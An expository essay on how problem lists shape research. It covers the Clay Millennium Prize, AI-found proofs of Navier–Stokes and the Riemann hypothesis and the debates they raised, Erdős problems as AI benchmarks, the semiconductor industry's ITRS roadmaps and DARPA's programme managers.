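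For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, a proof or a disproof can win the prize. A counterexample to one of the other conjectures can win the full prize if it effectively resolves the problem. If the problem only needs rewording, the Clay Mathematics Institute may pay a small sum from other funds. The institute does not have to explain its decisions, and it keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years unless its boards agree otherwise.

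The Millennium Prize review process is more careful than the informal consensus that judged Hilbert's problems, but it still relies on human readers. A two-year wait would not have exposed the flaw in Plemelj's answer to Hilbert's 21st problem, which stood for 82 years.

The institute has awarded the prize once, to Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He posted his proof online and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent several years checking it and publishing full accounts, and the institute announced the award in 2010. Perelman refused it, as he had the Fields Medal in 2006. He told the Russian news agency Interfax that Richard Hamilton, who devised the method used in the proof, deserved no less credit than he did. The institute spent the money on a post for young mathematicians in Paris.

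Anatoly Vershik, a mathematician in Perelman's home city of St Petersburg, objected to the prizes in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2007. He thought prizes on this scale belonged to show business, and was not surprised that the press had paid so much attention to the million dollars. He approved of the institute's grants for conferences and young researchers. Vershik also reported a reply from Arthur Jaffe, who ran the institute when it launched the prizes. Jaffe argued that Americans who saw someone earn a million dollars from mathematics would not discourage their children from taking it up. This fits the first of the institute's purposes, but it is hard to test because the prizes were news everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected students for comparison.

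### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous matter instead of molecules. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that they have solutions in a generalised sense. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against this by smoothing the motion.

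The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them would settle it. In statements A and B, solutions stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, solutions can break down.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found a proof of C and D. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They had a new internal model in training and set it to work on all six remaining problems and a few others. Many copies of the model worked as agents in groups. Agents in the same group could message one another, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of each problem.

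The agents first succeeded on an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to these equations can break down even without an outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents completed the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI published the proof and its Lean translation on 8 September.

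OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) across all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that this would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of the tokens, or $6.5 million at the same rate.

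The main idea came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their technique. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers into a flow with a singularity, but this made the outside force too irregular to satisfy the official problem. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. Individual terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

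The proof meets the official wording but leaves A and B undecided, so it does not show whether a viscous fluid can break down without an external force. Even a Clay problem, with its precise official text, can have a correct solution that leaves part of the original question unanswered.

### The dispute over credit

The rumour behind OpenAI's effort concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They had worked together for about a year, using models from both companies. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports Buckmaster's account that they obtained their key results on 15 August, including a breakdown of the Euler equations under a smooth outside force, and had a Lean-checked proof on 22 August. They were turning the machine-generated arguments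 into readable papers when they learned that word of their work had reached OpenAI. They published late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop."

OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority on their Euler result and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster, in his statement, appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to work he and Alpöge did with the company's models. OpenAI denies that anyone there saw the work before its release and points out that the two Euler results differ. It concedes that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible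 joint paper because of Alpöge's employer. The participants give conflicting accounts of these private conversations.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. If the institute ever considers awarding it, the rule about earlier insights will matter a great deal. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

The episode is unusually clear evidence that a problem list can direct research, since OpenAI took most of its targets from the institute's list. The prize money can hardly have been the reason, because the company does not want it and spent several times that amount. The list gave the company problems that everyone already accepted as difficult.

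### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line Lean proof as correct on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that outside checks confirmed it too.

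A month earlier, Buckmaster (2026) had imagined this event in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*. He wrote that a certified proof would turn thousands of theorems that assume the hypothesis into unconditional ones. But hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians would still want to know why it was true.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has taken a similar position. In September it said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was deliberately unhurried. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, acknowledges that Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and calls this a moment of enormous historic significance, but says that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute accepts that it wrote its rules when formal verification was much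 less developed. It maintains that their principles, which concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, still hold.

The word "understanding" does not appear in the rules, which require only general acceptance. When human readers did all the checking, the difference hardly mattered, because experts had to follow a proof before they would accept it. Lean now lets experts be certain that a proof is correct even if none of them has read it. By treating understanding as the source of acceptance, the institute has kept a requirement that a computer cannot meet on its own. Even if a journal published the Riemann proof immediately, the two-year wait would rule out a prize before December 2028.

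### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Tao did not habitually oppose AI. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

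The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems. But like Scholze, one of the signatories, they regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and object to AI companies using it as a benchmark. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Mathematicians would then spend years presenting, discussing and simplifying those ideas, until they reached a textbook that students could follow. The medallists fear that companies now announce results too quickly to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, and that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground."

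This is a case of Goodhart's law with an unusual cause, since the proofs are correct and nobody corrupted the measure. Solving a famous problem indicated understanding only because people could not solve one without understanding it.

More than 7,000 people had signed by the following week, but some mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, and the classification of finite simple groups took thousands of pages, more than any individual could absorb. Nguyen would regard it as a discovery and not a loss if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines.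 In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, blames mathematicians' own institutions. Doğan argues that departments count papers and journals compete for results, so it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with his attempt, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but he noticed that if you take the differences between neighbours in the sequence 1ⁿ, 2ⁿ, 3ⁿ and so on, then the differences of those, and keep going, you eventually reach the constant n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). The story illustrates the medallists' point that an attempt can be worth more than an answer. It also gives some reason for hope, because Gowers had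 started with cubes, a case that Leonhard Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier, and still learned from it because he did not know it had been solved.

The best test between these views is what happens to the AI proofs after publication, and the early evidence is mixed. OpenAI later released a far larger batch of results. The Chinese commentary *25位菲尔兹奖得主反对AI刷数学题，到底是为啥啊？* (数码前卫派, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 groups of open problems, about 160 of them with Lean proofs. It adds that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin had 16 problems he had studied for years solved at once. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the write-ups as sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations, and invites volunteers to improve them. People are therefore willing to digest the proofs, as Nguyen expects, but they are doing so after publication, and the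 proofs arrive much faster than they can read them.

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes a new proxy in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants universities to give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems. This would reward what the medallists value, but it would give up the great advantage of proof, that people can agree on whether one is correct.

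### The Erdős problems as a benchmark

The Clay list has only seven problems, all famous and very hard. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. He often offered his own money for solutions, from $10 for a minor problem to several thousand dollars for an important one, and a foundation in Iowa still honours the offers. Nobody had gathered the problems in one place until Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, put a couple of hundred on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the site, which began as a private memory aid, became a test for AI.

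Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core that showed the limits of human knowledge. He also chose the most sensible version of each ambiguous question, a task Hilbert had left to his successors. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, he changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved. By August 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

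AI developers found the collection useful partly because it was in one place. Its problems also ranged from easy to extremely hard, so even a weak system might solve a few and a strong one would not solve them all. Most were in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353, for a few hundred dollars each. This team attempted only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, so the choice of problems depended on how easily answers could be checked.

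The January result also exposed a weakness of the list as a test, because problems marked "open" had often been solved in old papers that nobody had found. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price thought they had the first Erdős problem solved by a language model unaided. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. They succeeded with a different problem ten days later.

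The most important result came on 20 May 2026 from an internal OpenAI model. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed his conjectured upper limit. The model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the question. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to a leading journal without hesitation. Human mathematicians improved the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. In this case, a machine's solution to a benchmark problem gave people ideas they could use elsewhere, which is what the medallists want from a solution.

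The benchmark also changed who worked on the problems. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, became one of the site's most active contributors and worked with Tao. He says he now owes many of his ideas to AI, but that his final proofs are simpler and more general than the AI's. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying because he saw no point once AI could do it. Tao stepped back from the site as well. Bloom now faces a stream of AI-written papers, each 100 to 200 pages long, that no human has read. These accounts are first-hand, but they come from only a few people.

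Some problem lists are now created as benchmarks. Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath: Open Problems, its set of unsolved research questions, and discusses the set in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt.

### Running out of good problems

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned in a series of posts that the stock of good open problems was being mined in a "non-renewable fashion." He granted that mathematics can never run out of questions, but finding some very distant digit of pi, for example, would teach nothing. He compared the situation to a country that is short of drinking water but surrounded by ocean. Useful problems are connected to other questions, and are neither too easy nor hopeless for current methods.

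In a later post in the series, Tao argued that AI makes such problems harder to recognise. Difficulty used to guide mathematicians towards promising questions, but AI has removed much of that difficulty. There is no clear boundary between what AI can and cannot do, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because the companies do not publish their failures. OpenAI's account of September fits this complaint, since it reports that agents tried the other five Millennium problems but not how far they got or where they got stuck.

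Tao's greatest concern was secrecy. He was writing a week after a rumour about someone's project had set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. If a rumour alone can do that, researchers have a reason to keep promising questions to themselves, which would undermine problem lists because they depend on people sharing such questions.

It is too early to tell whether mathematicians will stop sharing open problems, but at least one new list has appeared since. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, announced a public collection of open problems in applied mathematics, mainly for students and early-career researchers. Each entry states the problem precisely, explains its motivation and cites earlier work. These features make the problems easier both for newcomers to take up and for companies to give to their AI agents.

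## The semiconductor industry's technology roadmaps

Chip manufacturers competed fiercely, but for about 25 years they shared their open problems, something Tao worried mathematicians would stop doing once rivals could race to solve them. The manufacturers met regularly to publish tables of what the industry would need to be able to make in each coming year, and marked the entries that nobody yet knew how to achieve. These roadmaps grew out of a prediction that Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made in 1965 when he ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor.

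### From prediction to plan

An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors (tiny electronic switches) and other components on one piece of silicon. Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. Flamm (2004) points out in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that Moore expected manufacturers to do this by making much larger chips with existing methods, so his forecast did not rely on shrinking the components.

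In 1975 Moore analyzed why the number of components on a chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1960. He attributed a factor of 32 to denser components, a factor of 20 to larger chips, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in design. He thought further cleverness would add little, and predicted that doubling would soon take two years. Memory chips then quadrupled in capacity every three years, and people began to quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. Part of the law's reputation for accuracy comes from these revisions.

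Robert Dennard of IBM explained in 1974 how engineers could keep up this pace. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* sets out Dennard's rules. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and reduce its voltage by the same factor, k² times as many transistors fit in the same area and each circuit runs k times faster. The chip's power use per unit of area stays the same. Planners could therefore calculate several generations ahead what a chip would require.

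The formal plan came out of American rivalry with Japan, whose chipmakers overtook American ones in market share in the mid-1980s. In 1987 American firms set up a research consortium called SEMATECH, with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. A 1984 law had given such consortia partial protection from antitrust suits. In 1991 a government advisory committee co-sponsored a workshop called MicroTech 2000, which laid out how to get about one generation ahead of existing forecasts by 2000. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) reports that many in the industry thought this was unachievable and too expensive.

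The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) then took over the planning. It put Moore in charge of its technology committee and produced a national roadmap in 1992, with further editions in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Paolo Gargini, who led the American delegation, recalled that the first international effort required changes to more than half of the previous year's figures. The national editions had evidently left out much that foreign engineers knew.

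### How the industry produced an edition

*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) is a first-hand account of the process, since Spencer ran SEMATECH and Seidel chaired a working group. In 1992 there were 11 groups, each responsible for one part of chipmaking, such as packaging or lithography (printing the circuit pattern onto silicon with light). The groups circulated drafts, and in November about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days. They alternated between separate group sessions and joint ones, because a change in one group's requirements affected the others. The process cost about $1 million a year. The later ITRS had roughly 1,000 contributors, with a full edition every second year and updated tables in between.

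Each edition looked 15 years ahead, or five generations of three years each. The planners expected companies to pay for most of the work on the first two generations. Companies, universities and government would share the research needed for the next two. The last generation often had no known solution, and universities, government laboratories and consortia were mainly responsible for the work on it.

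The core of each edition was a set of tables. The table below gives some of the 2001 edition's requirements for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a small cell.

| Requirement | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the distance between neighbouring lines (nanometres) | 130 | 90 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Area of one memory cell (square micrometres) | 0.135 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.0122 | 0.0041 | 0.0019 |
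| Thickness of the cell's insulator, if it were silicon dioxide (nanometres) | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.084 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Time a cell must hold its charge (milliseconds) | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

In the original, each entry had a colour. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of a solution, and red meant that they knew of none. Engineers called a stretch of red the "red brick wall". The entries for the area of a memory cell were yellow from 2003 and red from 2013.

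A company that made lithography machines could see from this table that its customers would need to print 65-nanometre features in 2007 and 45-nanometre features in 2010. A supplier of materials could see that silicon dioxide would soon be inadequate. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments told a panel that a layer 0.8 nanometres thick contains fewer than three layers of atoms (National Research Council, *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, 2004). The 0.22 nanometres in the 2007 column would be less than one atomic layer. The industry therefore needed a material that could store the same charge in a thicker layer.

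The 1992 edition also set cost targets. It called for processing costs of $3.80 per square centimetre of silicon in 1998 and allotted 35% of that, about $1.33, to lithography. An equipment maker therefore knew the performance, the date and roughly the price it had to meet. It needed this information early because it had to start developing a new lithography machine years before anyone could order one.

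The roadmap influenced research because other organisations adopted it, although it did not assign the work to anyone and its editors avoided naming preferred solutions. SEMATECH arranged its programmes to match the roadmap, and the US government used it to help set funding priorities. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, through which chip firms pay for university research, reorganised its programme to follow the chapters of the 1994 edition. Because these bodies controlled budgets, their use of the roadmap is much better evidence of influence than the citations available for most problem lists.

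### The cost of a transistor

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip. To get from there to their cost, Flamm uses a simple identity:

cost per component = (processing cost per unit of area × area of the chip) ÷ number of components on the chip

A new generation of lithography typically made the smallest features 30% narrower, so each component took up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its former area. A new chip with four times as many components would therefore have twice the area. If processing a square centimetre costs the same as before, the chip costs twice as much to process, and the cost per component falls by half.

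If the cost of a component halves with each generation, it falls by 21% a year on a three-year cycle, since (1/2)^(1/3) is about 0.79, and by 29% a year on a two-year cycle, since (1/2)^(1/2) is about 0.71. After 12 years, the component costs a sixteenth of its original price on the three-year cycle and a sixty-fourth on the two-year cycle.

The assumption of constant processing cost is about right for the 1980s and 1990s. By one estimate, the cost per square centimetre rose by 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998. But the share of chips without defects also rose, and Flamm judges that the two trends roughly cancelled out.

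Actual prices fell faster than this, by about 30% a year from 1974 to 1995 after adjustment for quality. Flamm attributes the difference to designs that packed components more tightly, for example by building memory cells in three dimensions. As a result, the area of a memory chip grew only about 1.4 times per generation instead of doubling. The cost per component then falls to 35% of its previous level with each generation, a decline of 30% a year on a three-year cycle or 41% on a two-year cycle. The match with memory chip prices is not surprising, because Flamm took the figure of 1.4 from memory chips.

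In the late 1990s, however, the prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell by more than 60% a year, faster than even a two-year cycle with clever design can explain. Flamm thinks much of the excess decline was temporary, caused by factors such as swings in demand, stronger competition and shorter product lives.

### Did the roadmap speed up the industry?

Spencer took over SEMATECH in 1992 and made it a goal to cut the time between generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap kept the three-year schedule, but manufacturers introduced the next generation, with 250-nanometre features, a year early. The 1997 edition then adopted a two-year interval for the generation after that. So the published schedule changed after the first acceleration, which SEMATECH had already been seeking.

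Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, estimates how much the faster cycle lowered microprocessor prices. Cheaper manufacturing caused about half of the fall in quality-adjusted prices in the late 1990s, and the move to a two-year cycle caused perhaps one-sixth to one-third of that half, or between a twelfth and a sixth of the whole decline. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the extra speed that smaller transistors bring. But coordination was only one cause of the faster cycle, so only part of the effect can be credited to it.

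It is unclear how large a part the roadmap played, and Flamm's view shifted. In 2004 he wrote that it might be impossible to separate the effect of coordination from the effect of a large group of chipmakers announcing new targets, which gave suppliers a reason to believe the cycle would speed up. By 2009 he was more confident, and wrote that the roadmap "appears to have succeeded in altering the tempo of innovation." He was not a detached observer, since he had helped devise the government's policy of encouraging SEMATECH to admit foreign firms.

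The semiconductor industry had no counterpart that went without a roadmap, but Flamm's price data allow a crude comparison. The roadmap covered integrated circuits made by CMOS, the mainstream process, but not simple components sold singly, such as diodes and power transistors. The table shows annual changes in quality-adjusted prices.

| Product | 1991–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
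| DRAM | −8% | −53% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% |
| Diodes and other single components | +4% | −9% |

Price trends for the simple components also shifted sharply against their makers. Something other than the roadmap's schedule, perhaps falling demand or stronger competition, was probably pushing down prices across the industry. The shift was much larger for DRAM, so the faster cycle may have had some effect, but DRAM makers also faced new Korean and Taiwanese competitors. The simple components are also an imperfect comparison, because improvements in mainstream manufacturing can spread to simpler products.

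Doering, who represented the United States on the international roadmap committee, told the National Research Council panel that firms had adopted the two-year cycle for purely competitive reasons, but said the roadmap may have helped by putting "a stake in the ground" for companies to pass. On that account, the roadmap sped up the industry by giving every firm a date to beat rather than by coordinating their work.

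The roadmap was also meant to help American firms compete with Japanese ones, but it deserves little credit for their recovery. The United States had regained the largest market share by the early 1990s, too soon for the first edition to have had much effect. Japan's share kept falling for decades, even though its firms could use the same published tables and helped write them after 1998.

### Why Moore's law held for so long

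Many scholars regard Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Each company expected its rivals to bring out a new generation on schedule and had nothing to gain by slowing down alone, so it planned to keep up, even if everyone would have made more money at a slower pace. The best evidence that this competition set the pace, rather than the roadmap, is that the industry tried to slow down and failed. Firms complained about the cost of a two-year cycle, and the 1999 edition of the roadmap called for a return to three years, but manufacturers brought out the next generation in 2001, two years after the last.

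*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) gives Intel a much more deliberate role. Intel depended on other companies for the materials and machines it needed to keep shrinking its chips. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry, and set up the national and international roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of innovation. Lécuyer argues that skilful management of the roadmaps helped Intel to dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Moore headed the SIA's committee, which fits this account. But Intel could not have made the industry follow a schedule that other large firms found useless, and hundreds of engineers from competing companies gave up their time to write the roadmaps.

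A learning curve could explain the steady fall in costs without any prophecy or plan. In many industries, each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost per unit by a fixed percentage, so if output grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially. Chip production does involve learning, since the share of good chips from a factory rises with experience. This explanation also predicts some acceleration in the mid-1990s, because chip sales grew by more than 25% a year in 1993 and 1994, compared with a long-run average of a little over 15%. However, cheaper chips also increase sales, so output and cost would be correlated even if learning had very little effect.

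A learning curve also does not explain how dozens of separate suppliers had their machines and materials ready for the same generation of chips. A new lithography machine is of little use without the right light-sensitive coatings and measuring instruments. A shared timetable was most plausibly useful for this coordination. Competition probably set the pace and the roadmap probably made it easier for suppliers to keep up, though no one has measured the roadmap's effect.

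### What the roadmaps got wrong

The worst forecast concerned clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. The 2003 edition predicted a rise from 2.98 gigahertz that year to 53.2 gigahertz in 2018, or about 21% a year. Around 2018, processors often still ran at a little over 3 gigahertz.

The forecast failed because Dennard's rules stopped working. They require the voltage to fall as transistors shrink, but below a certain voltage a transistor no longer switches off properly and leaks current. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough, faster chips produced more heat than they could get rid of. Intel cancelled planned upgrades to its single-core desktop processors in 2004, and the industry turned to putting several processors on one chip. This speeds up only tasks that programmers can divide into parts that run at the same time. As Khan shows, the early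 roadmaps had extended the existing trends almost exactly. The transistor's gate length shrank faster than every edition predicted, while the forecasts for speed were too optimistic.

Forecasts about lithography erred more consistently, by expecting ordinary light to be replaced too early. Doering recalled that when he joined Texas Instruments, engineers expected printing with ordinary light to fail once features shrank to about 1 micrometre. In 2001 the industry was still using it at about a tenth of that size. Planners at that time expected its successor, extreme ultraviolet lithography, to be commercially available by 2008 at the latest. Khan found that manufacturers were still using the older light source in 2017 and planned to keep it for at least one more generation. With that source, they had to print fine patterns in several passes, which complicated production and made it harder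 to reduce costs.

Some equipment suppliers, whom the roadmap was supposed to help, lost money by taking its dates literally. They relied on it when developing machines for larger silicon wafers, 300 millimetres across, and were ready before their customers were. David Mowery, an economist on the National Research Council panel, did not blame the roadmap, because no roadmap can remove uncertainty. George Scalise of the SIA agreed that it was "not an architectural blueprint."

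Regular revision did not always make the forecasts more accurate. Kyu compares successive targets for the area of a memory cell. The 2003 edition gave a target of 0.0025 square micrometres for 2017. After a breakthrough in cell design, the 2009 and 2011 editions cut this to 0.0013. The 2017 edition of the successor roadmap gave that year's figure as 0.00265, so the forecast made 14 years ahead was far closer than those made six and eight years ahead.

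The colours were more useful than the exact numbers. The 2001 edition showed that nobody knew how to make the memory cells that the industry would want in 2013. By 2007 researchers had found a solution, which radically changed the structure, and it was ready for production by 2013. Kyu says that such breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years, so a warning 12 years ahead was only just early enough. Researchers would have seen the difficulty without the roadmap, but the tables gave them a date and an argument for funding.

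### Did a shared path narrow the search?

From the start, the roadmap covered only mainstream silicon CMOS. The 1994 edition justified this by noting that CMOS accounted for over 75% of the chip market. Mowery warned that such a consensus might suppress less orthodox alternatives.

Khan provides some evidence that the roadmap drew academic researchers towards the industry's most urgent short-term problems, as they increasingly cited it in grant proposals. At the same time, companies were closing or shrinking the central laboratories where they had done long-term research. The 1994 edition listed, under "Needs Not Addressed", a concern that the industry was doing too little to understand how far transistors could shrink. The 1997 edition contained little on the subject. The industry and the government later set up a programme of university centres to explore more creative options, but for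 much of the following decade its money went only to research on silicon CMOS.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the narrow focus did much harm. CMOS kept improving for decades and overtook rival processes even in areas where engineers had thought the rivals superior, such as radio circuits. The ITRS covered unconventional devices from the early 2000s. In the middle of that decade, chip firms created the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to find a replacement for the CMOS transistor, but by 2017 no one had found one. Researchers may have started too late, but it is equally possible that no good replacement existed. Firms that knew CMOS well would have had strong reasons to stay with it in any case.

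### Why the ITRS ended

The ITRS worked best when many chipmakers bought from even more suppliers. Suppliers could all learn from it at once what their customers would need, and everyone could use the results of shared research. Khan argues that rising costs ended these conditions. The number of companies with leading-edge factories fell from 29 in 2001 to eight by 2015. With so few customers left, a supplier could ask them directly what they wanted.

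The remaining companies also had less reason to pay for research that would help their rivals. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC each bought a stake in ASML, the leading developer of extreme ultraviolet machines, instead of relying on a consortium to develop the technology. Research organisations began to offer projects for individual members. SEMATECH closed as an independent body in the mid-2010s.

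Meanwhile the economic case for following Moore's law was weakening. From 2013 some firms presented data showing that the cost per transistor had begun to rise in the newest generations, so the assumption of falling costs behind three decades of planning no longer held for them. Intel said that its own costs were still falling. Phones had also replaced personal computers as the fastest-growing use for chips, and phone chips sold for much lower prices.

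SEMATECH and the Semiconductor Research Corporation last supported the ITRS in 2013. *The chips are down for Moore's law* (*Nature*, February 2016) reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing Moore's law. The final edition of the ITRS came out that July, and the SIA then withdrew its sponsorship too.

The ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), appeared in 2017 under the IEEE, an international society of engineers. Its agenda is broader than that of the ITRS, which had already begun to consider functions, such as sensing and wireless communication, that do not improve just because transistors shrink. The IRDS kept the long tables of targets, but in its first edition the red brick wall for memory cells was only four years away, compared with 12 in 2001. If a breakthrough still takes 12 to 15 years to reach production, a four-year warning comes too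 late for researchers to start looking for one.

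## DARPA programmes

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) lets one official choose a direction and pay people to follow it, whereas the chip roadmaps spread planning across about a thousand contributors, none of whom could order anyone to do the work. The government founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to prevent further technological surprises. The agency has no laboratories of its own and relies on outside researchers. According to Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, it had little more than 100 staff and a budget of $3 billion around 2010. Other parts of the US government have copied it, and Britain has done so with its agency ARIA.

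### What a programme manager does

DARPA programme managers design research programmes, pick the teams and can stop their funding. Most come from universities or industry and leave after three to five years. Fuchs drew on more than 50 interviews to describe how managers worked on four semiconductor technologies between 1992 and 2008.

Managers visited military bases to learn what the services needed, invited leading scientists to suggest solutions, and kept asking researchers what they were finding. One manager recalled how he came to fund work on silicon-germanium, an alloy used in faster transistors. A professor showed him a graph of how an electrical property of the alloy changed with its germanium content. The graph had only two data points, and the manager replied that "two dots don't make a program." The professor faxed him a third the next day and received a small grant. The manager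 then called a researcher at IBM, learned that his group was studying the same effect, and gave the group about $2 million.

Managers often pay several teams to attack one problem in different ways. One told Fuchs that he funded six because he did not know which approach would work. If he had funded only four and all had failed, one of the two he left out might have worked. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002) suggests that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. If each approach has a 15% chance of success, independent of the others, the probability that at least one of n approaches works is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 48% for four teams and 62% for six. Extra teams help much less if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

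DARPA also required the teams it funded to present their work to one another at workshops. Two leading silicon-germanium researchers at different institutions never published or patented together, but they heard about each other's results there. The agency's support could also bring in other money. A manager said DARPA's support had convinced IBM to spend its own funds, and a professor said National Science Foundation grants usually followed DARPA's.

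Fuchs's evidence is better on how managers work than on how much they achieve. Two of the four technologies she studied had already reached production lines, and industry planners had named the other two as potentially critical. Her sample therefore provides little evidence about ideas that managers backed but that failed. Many of her interviewees had also run the programmes or received money from them.

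### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, drew up questions for anyone proposing a programme. The version in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has eight. In paraphrase, they are:

1. What is the goal, in words that a non-specialist can follow?
2. How do people tackle the problem now, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What is the new idea, and why should it work?
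4. Who would benefit from success, and how?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will the work cost?
7. When will it finish?
8. What tests, partway through and at the end, will show whether it has succeeded?

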